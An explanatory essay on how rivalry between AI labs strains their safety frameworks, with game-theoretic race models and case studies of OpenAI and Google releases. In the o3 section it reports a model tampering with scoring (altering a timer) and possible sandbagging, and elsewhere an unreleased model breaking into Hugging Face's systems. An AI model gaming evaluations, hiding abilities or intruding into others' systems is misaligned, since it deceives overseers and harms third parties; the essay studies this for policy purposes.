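# How competition to release AI coding models strains labs' published safety commitments

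## What labs promise to check before a release, and why rivalry works against it

A safety framework is a document in which an AI lab, a company that trains advanced AI models, sets out which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it must do if a model has them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts. Several of these companies also compete to sell the best coding model, meaning a model that writes, tests and repairs software. New versions sometimes appear only weeks apart, so a rival may release first while a lab is still running safety tests.

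OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached "Critical", the higher of two danger levels. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had early evidence in August 2026 that its next model, Astra, might have reached that level in hacking, and it was still planning the update. OpenAI released the model on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at Critical.

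Rivalry may or may not explain that order of events. OpenAI said on 1 September that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections, which a lab that only wanted to be first probably would not have done. Judging a case like this requires reading the rules closely and having some idea of how competition affects a lab that has to follow them.

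### A release under the Preparedness Framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, dated 15 April 2025, replaced a first version from December 2023. It covers three areas of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means AI that speeds up AI research. For each area, OpenAI describes two capability thresholds, High and Critical, which are levels of dangerous ability that require extra safeguards. A model at High significantly widens an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as at least thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at Critical opens a new route to such harm, with no ready precedent. The framework requires safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model at High. At Critical, it also requires them during development, which must halt until OpenAI has worked out what those safeguards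 should be.

OpenAI first decides whether a launch falls under its rules. They apply to any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, unless OpenAI has already dealt with the risks in an earlier report. Examples include every frontier model (a model at or near the highest general capability of its time) that OpenAI plans to release, any agent that substantially extends the frontier even if only staff use it, and major changes in how people can use an older model. Incremental updates count only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments, decides unclear cases and has a role in nearly every later step. Deciding whether the rules apply takes little time but can be circular, because nobody knows that an update has brought an unexpected jump until somebody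 has tested it.

A covered model then goes through automated capability evaluations, which test whether it has reached a threshold. Testers cannot let a model attack a real power grid, so they use proxy evaluations, which measure something easier that stands in for the ability of concern, such as how many staged hacking exercises the model solves. OpenAI sets in advance a score that would suggest the model may have crossed the threshold. The tested version should be about as dangerous as a determined attacker could make it, with the highest settings, the best supporting software and almost no refusals, which can mean preparing a separate variant of the model. Even then, OpenAI treats the score as a lower bound, because users keep finding better ways to draw ability out of a model. Preparing the variant takes some work, but the tests then run largely by themselves.

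Staff compile the scores into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or it can ask for what OpenAI calls a deep dive: attacks on the model by human experts, assessments by outside evaluators, or laboratory studies of whether the model helps people with biology. A deep dive can take weeks, but it is optional. If the automated scores stay below their preset marks, the group may recommend no further action. OpenAI adds that the scores inform a "holistic judgment", so the group can also depart from them.

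For a model at High, OpenAI writes a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could lead to severe harm, the safeguard against each, the evidence that it works and the risk that remains. Misuse safeguards stop people from using the model to cause severe harm. They include training the model to refuse, monitoring how customers use it and limiting access to trusted users. Misalignment safeguards protect against harmful actions the model takes without being asked, for example by keeping it in a sealed-off computing environment or having a second AI monitor it. Long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions towards a severe harm without human direction, is relevant to these safeguards. In February 2026, a dispute arose over how autonomy, cybersecurity and misalignment safeguards fit together in the text. New safeguards take a long time to build and test against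 attacks, but OpenAI can reuse old ones and expects most launches to need few additions.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards too weak and proposes stronger ones. It is supposed to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". A marginal-risk clause also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards, on certain conditions, if a rival has released a comparable model without them.

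The group only advises. OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the CEO or a person the CEO designates, makes the decision. The leadership can accept whatever risk remains and can decide without the group, which in the framework's wording cannot "filibuster". It also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. So unless the board intervenes, the executive responsible for the company's sales also decides whether a test was good enough.

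Finally, for major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish what it tested, the results in each area and its reasons for going ahead, plus a description of the safeguards if the model is above High. Labs usually put this in a system card, the safety report published with a model, which Google and some others call a model card. The framework contains no deadline for publication, but OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, promises the findings "with each frontier model release".

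None of these steps sets a minimum testing time, so a lab can comply after three days of testing or three months. OpenAI has a fast track for urgent reviews, but it is meant for risks that develop suddenly, and the text doesn't mention competitors' launch dates. The standard for safeguards is also loose, since they must "sufficiently minimize" the risk but no figure defines what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, credits version 2 with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together, but objects that the sections on safeguards give no level of assurance and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment". That seems right about anything an outsider could enforce, because outsiders can see whether a report exists but can seldom tell whether the safeguards in it were enough.

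Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the two other labs that matter most here, have frameworks related to OpenAI's. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in 2023, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its own pair of reports parallels Anthropic's. Anthropic arranged its safeguards in numbered levels. For a long time it went further than OpenAI in one respect, by making a general promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but it dropped that promise in version 3 in February 2026. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "Critical Capability Levels" ("critical" has a different meaning there than at OpenAI) and emphasizes early-warning tests, which are meant to flag a model before it reaches a level.

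Most such risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, as Bengio and colleagues note, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of it into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), for example, has been in force since January 2026.

### Why coding models strain the procedure

When a lab improves its coding model, it also improves the abilities that its thresholds describe. A model that can find flaws in a customer's code can also find them in other people's software, and OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity refers to automating the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities. Its High threshold for self-improvement is a model whose effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, which is close to how coding agents are marketed. Customers also pay for models that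 can work on long tasks unsupervised, and building them brings long-range autonomy closer.

The Astra tests show coding and cybersecurity abilities rising together. In August 2026, the model's internal results showed "significant advancements in agentic coding and cybersecurity" (in agentic coding, the model plans and acts on its own). Based on those results and the views of experts, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*.

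A lab can reduce the risk that its model will help someone make biological weapons by removing some dangerous material from the training data, which most customers will never miss. It can't do the same with programming and still have a coding model to sell. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) uses coding as an example of the trade-off between safety and usefulness. Strong coding ability is highly valuable to legitimate users, but attackers could misuse it, and limiting it can hurt a lab's commercial aims.

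OpenAI gave the pace of model development as a reason for rewriting its tests. Better reasoning methods let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it built automated evaluations that it says "can keep up with this faster cadence". The text supports reading this either as sensible engineering or as fitting the safety process to a commercial schedule. Careful testing has become harder over the same period. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. A few months earlier, Bengio and colleagues observed that the speed of development also leaves little time to try safeguards under realistic conditions.

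Frequent small updates also weaken the scope rule. Under version 2, when OpenAI further trains a model that is below High, the resulting model ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in capability. Six updates might each pass as a modest step, even if together they amount to a new model.

Finally, developers can easily switch from one lab's model to another's. Many coding tools let users choose a model from a menu, and a firm that connects its own software to a model can often replace it with a rival's after some adjustment and testing. A lab that falls a few weeks behind can therefore lose business quickly. However, customers who came for an early release can also leave when a competitor's model appears.

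### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the standard formal account of this pressure and predates the coding market. It models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, where each can get ahead by skimping on safety.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ measures how much capability counts compared with cutting corners on safety. At μ = 2,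 the capability gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams is twice what a team could add to its score by dropping every precaution.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and all choose the same *s*. One team now considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the move gains ε*se*/μ. Against that, the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its project is now riskier, which costs ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting when gain and cost balance:

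*s* = μ / (*en*), or full safety if μ is at least *en*.

The result is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. With two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. Halving the enmity between the two rivals gives full safety under the formula. In this model, more rivals and more hostility raise the risk, while the race is safer when ability mostly decides who wins.

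The surprising result concerns information. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which all teams know everyone's. Putting two teams with *e* = 1 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | μ = 1 | μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 33% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 42% |

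A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When every team's strength is public, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead over the runner-up allows, so a narrow lead means few precautions. The ranking does not always hold, because full openness can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low. Coding labs are probably closest to the public case, since they publish comparisons with their rivals' scores on launch day, and the leads are often narrow.

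Competition pushes coding labs in the same direction as the teams in the model, toward less caution, but these percentages are not forecasts. In the model, teams race once for a prize only one can win, whereas coding labs compete at every release and several can succeed at once.

### Two weeks or six: an illustration

Suppose two labs have equally good coding models ready on the same day, and each must choose between a two-week and a six-week test. The numbers here are invented, and the customers are worth 100 in total. If the labs ship together, each gets 50. If one ships four weeks before the other, it gets 70 and its rival gets 30. The short test misses a serious flaw 10% of the time and the long one 2%. A missed flaw costs the lab 100 in repairs, refunds and lost trust, so the expected cost is 10 after a short test and 2 after a long one.

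| | Lab B tests six weeks | Lab B tests two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A tests six weeks** | A 48, B 48 | A 28, B 60 |
| **Lab A tests two weeks** | A 60, B 28 | A 40, B 40 |

Lab A does better with the short test whatever Lab B does. It gets 60 instead of 48 if Lab B runs the six-week test, and 40 instead of 28 if Lab B runs the short one. The same is true for Lab B, so both run the short test and get 40, when they could each have had 48 by running the six-week test. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither lab is reckless, because each may sincerely prefer that both run six-week tests but be unwilling to run them alone.

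Testing for two weeks instead of six gains a lab customers worth 20 but adds eight percentage points to the risk of missing a flaw. The shorter test is the better choice only if the lab's loss from a missed flaw is below 250, since 8% of 250 is 20. Legal liability, damage to the lab's reputation, and the loss of customers such as banks or hospitals after a breach can all raise that figure. Above 250, the six-week test is the better choice for both labs, even without an agreement between them. If half of the early customers return to the rival once it releases its model, the head start is worth only 10 and the break-even point falls to 125. Harm to outsiders doesn't affect the calculation unless someone makes the lab pay for it.

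The model by Armstrong and colleagues also leaves out courts, customers and reputations. They suggest refinements, such as uncertain knowledge of capability, different levels of enmity between teams, and a race that unfolds over time. Repetition matters most for coding models, because a lab that waits this month can see whether its rival waits next month and respond in kind. Labs might also openly agree to wait, although competition law gets in the way. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman, OpenAI's CEO, said in September 2026 that his company would match a commitment by Anthropic on evaluators, while Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, was asking for an antitrust waiver so that labs could coordinate. Six weeks of testing also need not delay a release by that long. Version 2 provides for tests on a model still in development, at least where OpenAI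 foresees a severe risk, and a lab that starts testing early loses less of its lead.

### Five kinds of gap

A launch can fail to match a lab's safety framework in five ways, which differ in how serious they are and who can detect them.

1. A check skipped. The lab releases a model without a test or an internal report that its own text calls for.
2. A check shortened. The test takes place, but with less time or fewer experts than before, or than the testers say they needed. Because version 2 sets no minimum, this may break no rule at all.
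3. A check done but reported late or not at all. The lab has results, and the public gets the model first.
4. A model declared outside the rules. The lab argues that the release is too small an update, or is not a frontier model, and that the procedure therefore does not apply.
5. A rule changed or reinterpreted. The lab edits the framework shortly before a launch, or reads an existing sentence in a way that lets the model through. At OpenAI, changes to the framework take the same route as a release: the Safety Advisory Group recommends and the leadership decides.

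Outsiders can tell from the dates when a system card is late, but they usually learn of a shortened test only if someone inside the lab talks. Exemptions and new readings of a rule lead to the longest arguments, because the lab can point to wording that seems to support it. Astra is a borderline case of the fifth kind. OpenAI had written that it *expected* to revise its framework before reaching Critical, which is weaker than a promise. On 18 August 2026, it was already treating the model as possibly Critical but had not yet made the revision.

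### Signs that rivalry was the cause

Labs can fall short of their commitments for reasons other than competition. Staff may misjudge a model, people may interpret an ambiguous sentence differently in good faith, or a lab may replace a slow test with an automated one because it measures the same thing for less money. OpenAI gave this kind of explanation in the summer of 2026, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it underestimated what the model could do. Haste may have contributed, but his explanation provides no evidence of it.

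Four sorts of evidence can tie a gap to rivalry, and none is enough alone.

Timing is the easiest evidence of competitive pressure to find and the easiest to overrate. In a crowded market, the fact that a lab cut a test short in the week a competitor launched is weak evidence on its own. If three rivals each launch every six weeks, on dates unrelated to one another, the chance that at least one of those launches falls within three days of any given date is 1 − (5/6)³, or about 42%. A launch that the lab moved forward after learning of a rival's plans is much better evidence.

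Insiders can report the reason a manager gave for a deadline, which dates alone don't show. But their testimony is skewed, because people who quit in anger talk more than people who stayed and thought the tests were fine. Anonymous accounts are also hard to check. Several independent accounts that agree on details, such as the number of days testers had, deserve more weight than one person's view of the company's culture.

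A lab's statements are the strongest evidence when they go against its interest, so an admission that it shortened a test because of a competitor would count for a lot. General remarks about racing are weaker evidence, since a lab may make them to excuse itself or to argue for rules that would also bind its rivals. Labs also praise competition. In November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it "drives progress" and gives people choice. Statements about what a lab gives up by being cautious are more useful. Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI's shift of focus towards safety would come at a cost and would be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

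The last sort of evidence is comparison with a lab that faced the same pressure and waited. Such cases exist, which suggests that rivalry alone does not decide whether a lab waits. In August 2026 OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release, with its largest planned run still on hold. It also reported that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI was competing for the same customers as before, but the pause came just after a break-in by one of its own models and with signs that another might be at the Critical level, so the danger was unusually visible. Comparing OpenAI with a lab that hurried is fair only if both knew about equally much of the risk.

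## 2023 to April 2025: Hurried tests and missing safety reports

Before most labs had a safety framework, they made promises to governments about testing. In July 2023, the Biden administration brought leading AI companies to the White House, where Google, OpenAI and others signed voluntary commitments. More than a dozen companies had signed by the end of the year.

The labs promised red-teaming, in which their own staff and outsiders deliberately attack a model to find out what harm it can do. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the attacks would cover misuse, risks to society, and national security dangers such as biological weapons and hacking. The promise applies to "all major public releases of new models within scope".

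The companies also promised to report their findings "for all new significant model public releases", according to a summary by SSTI, an American non-profit that follows innovation policy. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes the contents Google had agreed to, which include safety evaluations (including those of dangerous capabilities, to the extent they can be responsibly disclosed), the model's main limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

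How many models the reporting commitment covers depends on the word "currently". The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* limits the scope to models "overall more powerful than any currently released models", and lists GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others of that summer among the released models. If "currently" means July 2023, nearly every later flagship is in scope, because nearly all of them beat GPT-4. If it means the day of each launch, a lab owes a report only when its new model is more powerful than every model already released. Nolan and Kahn took the second reading. The first fits the wording better, since a moving standard would hardly need a list of that summer's models.

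In October 2023 Google and other companies also accepted a voluntary code from the G7 group of countries, with a similar duty to report what their systems can and can't do. On 21 May 2024, 16 companies signed a further set of commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks, according to the UK government, which secured the agreement together with South Korea.

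The Seoul signatories also promised "public transparency on the implementation" of their safety measures, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit (UK government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). They agreed to explain how outsiders, such as governments and academics, take part in assessing their models. The Washington promise requires a report for each significant release, whereas a lab could arguably satisfy the Seoul one with a general account of its methods. Neither set of commitments includes a minimum testing time or a deadline for publication.

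### One week for GPT-4o

In the first version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. It rated a model's risk in each area from low to critical, before and after safeguards, and promised to release only models rated medium or below with safeguards in place. It also planned safety drills at least once a year, partly to test its emergency responses against "the pressures of our business or our culture". OpenAI was therefore already considering commercial pressure in December 2023, but it set no minimum time for its tests.

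Within five months, OpenAI had its first big chance to use the new procedure, when it released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. That summer, the Washington Post described the testing in an article that the Sun Journal republished. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressed to hurry the tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing had begun, and the testers then compressed the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees.

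OpenAI disputed the conclusion but little of the timeline. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", that the launch had been stressful for its teams, and that OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. An anonymous representative of the team that ran the tests said a week had been enough to complete them, but he conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it".

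He also described preparations that make the week look less reckless. In April he and company leaders had agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team did dry runs for a few weeks and had human evaluators waiting in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyze the results.

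The fallback was sensible, and it would have kept a dangerous model off the market if the tests had caught the danger. But under that plan, everything except the launch date could change. The warning to the Safety Advisory Group is more troubling, because a group that only advises can't give good advice on results it has barely had time to read.

OpenAI did not break its framework by shortening the tests, since it still ran them and no text specified how long they should take. The evidence that the tests were shortened is unusually good because a company representative confirmed it, against OpenAI's own interest. The evidence that competition caused the rush is weaker. GPT-4o came out the day before Google's annual developer conference, whose date Google had announced well ahead, but nobody in the Post's account names a competitor as the reason for the deadline. William Saunders, a former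 OpenAI research engineer, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He had resigned in February, before these tests, so he can speak to the company's habits but not to this case.

Held said that OpenAI had committed to allocating more time in future. The representative recalled the team concluding, "Let's not do it again."

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing card

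In early 2025, the complaints shifted from hurried tests to late safety reports. On 2 February, OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes up what it finds, but it didn't publish the system card until weeks later. According to OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, the company completed its safety tests and internal reviews before giving the tool to Pro subscribers, then did further testing before a broader release. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists the launch among several OpenAI moves that worried safety experts that spring. Starting with a small group of users is a reasonable precaution, and a card written after the extra testing can contain more information. But while paying customers used the product during those weeks, outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's word about the tests.

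Google's case was harder to defend. It launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, while advertising it as its most capable model yet and saying it "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins". On 2 April a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that Google had tested the model before release, using development evaluations and "assurance evaluations", and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Google still hadn't published a card. The spokesperson didn't answer questions about whether Google had submitted the model to the British or American government institutes that test AI systems, although Britain's had received earlier Gemini models. Google published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch, and a full technical report in June.

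Google said the model card could wait until the model was ready for general use because this release was "experimental". That defence has some merit, since a lab that is still changing a model may not want to write a report that will be out of date in a month, and early users can find problems that testers missed. But the companies had promised reports for significant public releases, and the passages quoted here contain no exception for experimental ones. Google was also advertising the model's benchmark lead, which makes it hard to argue that the release was too minor to count. On either reading of "currently", a model that Google ranked above its competitors was within the scope of the White House commitments.

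If the spokesperson was right about the tests, Google finished them before launch and reported them late. The delay then saved at most the days needed to write and approve the model card, though a company competing for the top benchmark scores might care about those days. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure on companies to be first and best had grown, and Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, said that they were releasing models too quickly in a "competitive rush". Neither claimed to know why Google's card was late. Nolan and Kahn also note that the new Trump administration favoured lighter regulation, which made it less risky for companies to ignore a promise made to its predecessor.

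### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which it promoted for coding, and published no system card for it. OpenAI said this was because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Version 2 of the company's Preparedness Framework is dated 15 April, so the December 2023 version still applied to this launch.

That text contains no exemption for models below the frontier. OpenAI had promised to test "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", and its ratings included programming ability. A model reached medium on autonomy if, with basic supporting software, it could carry out well-specified coding tasks in a small, self-contained project. It reached high if it could do open-ended machine-learning work in a production codebase, and that work was a significant step towards AI improving itself. A better coding model moves up this scale almost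 by definition. OpenAI was promoting GPT-4.1 for its coding ability, so it could hardly call the change trivial, and its promise therefore required the tests.

Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI ran the tests, and the old framework didn't require it to disclose them. In that framework, OpenAI mentioned system cards only as an example of an existing safety practice. It promised to keep a "Scorecard" of current risk levels but not to publish a report with each model, so leaving out the system card broke with OpenAI's custom but didn't violate the framework.

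Under version 2, OpenAI has a better argument than the one it gave. The scope rule in section 3.2 covers deployments that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, and frontier models are only one of its examples. On 16 April, OpenAI reported that o3, its new reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), was below High in all three areas. If GPT-4.1 was weaker than o3, it was presumably also below High, so the rule would not apply to it.

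"Weaker" has to hold in each area separately, because a model that is weaker on average can still be stronger in one area. A model tuned for coding might be stronger in cybersecurity. A two-page card with the hacking scores would have shown whether this one was, and would have taken little effort to publish.

The publication rules in version 2 are even looser, because OpenAI doesn't define the "major deployments" they cover. A coding model that thousands of firms build into their products could easily be a major deployment without being a frontier model. Whether the White House commitments covered GPT-4.1 depends on what "currently" means in them. If it refers to 2023, when the commitments were made, GPT-4.1 only had to beat GPT-4, which it did. If it refers to the time of release, GPT-4.1 had to beat every model on sale in April 2025, and OpenAI effectively said in its statement that it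 didn't.

Rivalry explains OpenAI's case less well than Google's. A lab in a hurry publishes its card late, but OpenAI decided not to publish one, which saves no time before launch if the tests are done. The exemption was useful because it saved time over many launches, since a lab that releases a model every few weeks would otherwise have to write a card for each one. A similar argument came up in 2026 over "Pro" versions of models that had no cards of their own.

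### o3 and the testing that took days

The Financial Times reported on 11 April 2025, three days before GPT-4.1's release, that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and money it spent on safety testing. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary by Investing.com. OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently been given just days to evaluate its models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* links the shortened testing to o3, which was about to launch, and contrasts it with the six months of testing for GPT-4.

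According to The Decoder's account of the report, insiders said OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. This is better evidence of rivalry than anything in the GPT-4o case, because it comes from several people close to the work and names the competitors. But the sources were anonymous, and they may have been repeating their own assumptions rather than what a manager had told them.

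OpenAI responded that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could account for much of the drop from six months to days. A computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, and a lab can reuse the questions it already has. So the comparison with GPT-4 doesn't by itself show that OpenAI was testing o3 less thoroughly.

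The complaint about fine-tuning is more serious, and automation doesn't address it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on specialized data, such as data about viruses, in this case to see how dangerous someone could make it. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had done this only with older and less capable models. The company replied that there was no standard requirement for such tests and that it followed best practice.

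But OpenAI had committed in its December 2023 framework to run its evaluations on "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", with no safeguards in place. That text was still in force when the newspaper published its report. If the newspaper's sources were right, OpenAI had released models such as o1 and o3-mini without a check that its own framework required, which is a worse failing than compressing the GPT-4o tests into a week.

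Four days later, version 2 removed the general promise. OpenAI now tests a variant of the model that almost never refuses, and gives fine-tuning as an example of what to do when it plans to release a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. This has some logic, because only people who can retrain a model can exploit what retraining would unlock. But in the change log, OpenAI calls the new passage "more detail on our capability elicitation approach", a description that doesn't reveal that it dropped a promise. OpenAI may have changed the rule because of the criticism or drafted the change long before, but either way, o3, released on 16 April, didn't have to meet the old one.

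The switch also changed which risks o3 was rated for. OpenAI (2025) states in the system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini that they were the first models launched under version 2. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that day that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI had moved persuasion out of the framework and into its general usage rules, so the Safety Advisory Group gave o3 no persuasion rating. There's no sign that o3 would have failed one. Still, when a lab replaces its rules the day before a major launch, it's difficult to tell which version the model would have passed.

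Several outside groups tested o3. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems can work on their own, had 15 days with earlier checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved before training finished. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* gives the period as three weeks, perhaps counting from first access to release. Either period was longer than METR had for GPT-4.5 in February, when it received a checkpoint one week before launch. METR still called its o3 evaluation "preliminary".

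In those 15 days, METR estimated that o3 could succeed half the time on tasks lasting about an hour and a half, which was better than any other public model and ahead of METR's earlier projections. METR also found that the model cheated in about 1% of attempts. In one exercise, o3 was supposed to make a piece of software run faster, but in 5 of 24 runs it tampered with the scoring instead, for example by altering the timer so that the software appeared extremely fast. METR did not conclude that o3 posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

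Better access would have helped METR more than extra days. OpenAI shared only a subset of its internal results. METR saw no sign that o3 was sandbagging, or hiding abilities during a test, but according to OpenAI's summary of the findings, such behaviour might not have been detectable in the model's outputs. Detecting it reliably would probably require studying the model's internal reasoning. A former OpenAI technical employee had told the Financial Times that testing checkpoints was bad practice because the lab goes on changing the model afterwards. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final versions, but outsiders who have worked only with a checkpoint cannot verify this.

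OpenAI later did better in this respect. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for that summer called the group's evaluation of GPT-5 "a big step forward". METR had used an AI system to review the model's reasoning, and OpenAI had answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading.

### Tests built for a faster schedule

In version 2, OpenAI made its answer about automation a principle. It said automated tests would keep up with its more frequent releases, and "periodic deeper dives" would confirm that those tests still measure the right thing.

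Besides being fast, automated tests let staff compare models on the same test and repeat it during training, before a model is finished. A lab that relied on months of expert work for each model would probably test fewer of its updates.

The weak point is that OpenAI calls the deep dives "periodic" without saying how often they will happen. In them, human experts have to check that the proxy scores still track real danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI ran a deep dive every six months and released a model every six weeks. About four models would appear for each deep dive, and the last would be released based on a check made several versions earlier. If the newest model can do something its predecessors couldn't, such as working around an obstacle that used to stop them, the scores may no longer track the danger.

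OpenAI also lists frequent deployments among the ways in which "our environment is changing", next to the growing number of competing labs. But OpenAI chooses its own release dates. Although better methods allowed frequent launches and competition encouraged them, the company could have released fewer models to fit the slower pace of expert testing. Instead, it adapted the tests to the schedule. That settled in advance whether a launch should wait for slower tests, which a safety framework might have left open for each release. Version 2 also moves away from the safety drills of 2023, in favour of what OpenAI calls a more durable approach of continuous red-teaming.

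### The marginal-risk clause

Competition appears openly in section 4.3, which has no counterpart in the 2023 framework. Another developer might release a model at High or Critical without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that area, on these conditions:

- It judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
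- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The case for the clause is that a lab may achieve little by holding back alone. If a rival's model offers the same help, an attacker whom OpenAI refuses can use that model instead. Meanwhile, OpenAI's safeguards still annoy legitimate customers, such as security researchers, by blocking harmless requests. Some will move to the rival, so more AI use will take place under weaker protections. A careful lab that loses its customers also loses money for safety research and much of its influence over the industry.

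The strength of that argument depends on what attackers do. In a hypothetical example, an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past the rival's safeguards and a 2% chance of getting past OpenAI's. If OpenAI then relaxes its safeguards until the chance is 8%, they are still stricter than the rival's.

| What the attacker does | Chance of success before | Chance of success after |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the rival's model | 10% | 10% |
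| Tries both, and the safeguards fail independently | 11.8% | 17.2% |
| Can use only OpenAI's model | 2% | 8% |

OpenAI's restraint is valuable in every row except the first. That row is plausible for a skilled attacker who compares models and picks the one with the weakest safeguards. It's less plausible for the many people who use whichever product they already have, and OpenAI has more users than most. So having a careless rival doesn't show that lowering safeguards is harmless. To meet its own first condition, OpenAI would need evidence about how attackers behave.

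The argument hardly applies to harm that a model causes without being asked. An attacker needs only one model, so a second adds little risk if the first is good enough. But two poorly controlled models are two separate sources of accidents. If each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is almost 2%. The clause still applies to safeguards in general, including those against misalignment.

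Critics object that such clauses let the least careful lab set the level for everybody, which is partly right. OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, so the clause can't start a spiral in which labs keep undercutting one another. But OpenAI can lower its safeguards to just above the rival's, however weak those are. If other labs adopt the same rule, they can all end up slightly above the worst performer, which then faces less embarrassment and has less reason to improve. OpenAI acknowledges this danger, saying it wants to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". It doesn't say how much more protective its safeguards must remain, or that it would restore them if the rival improved.

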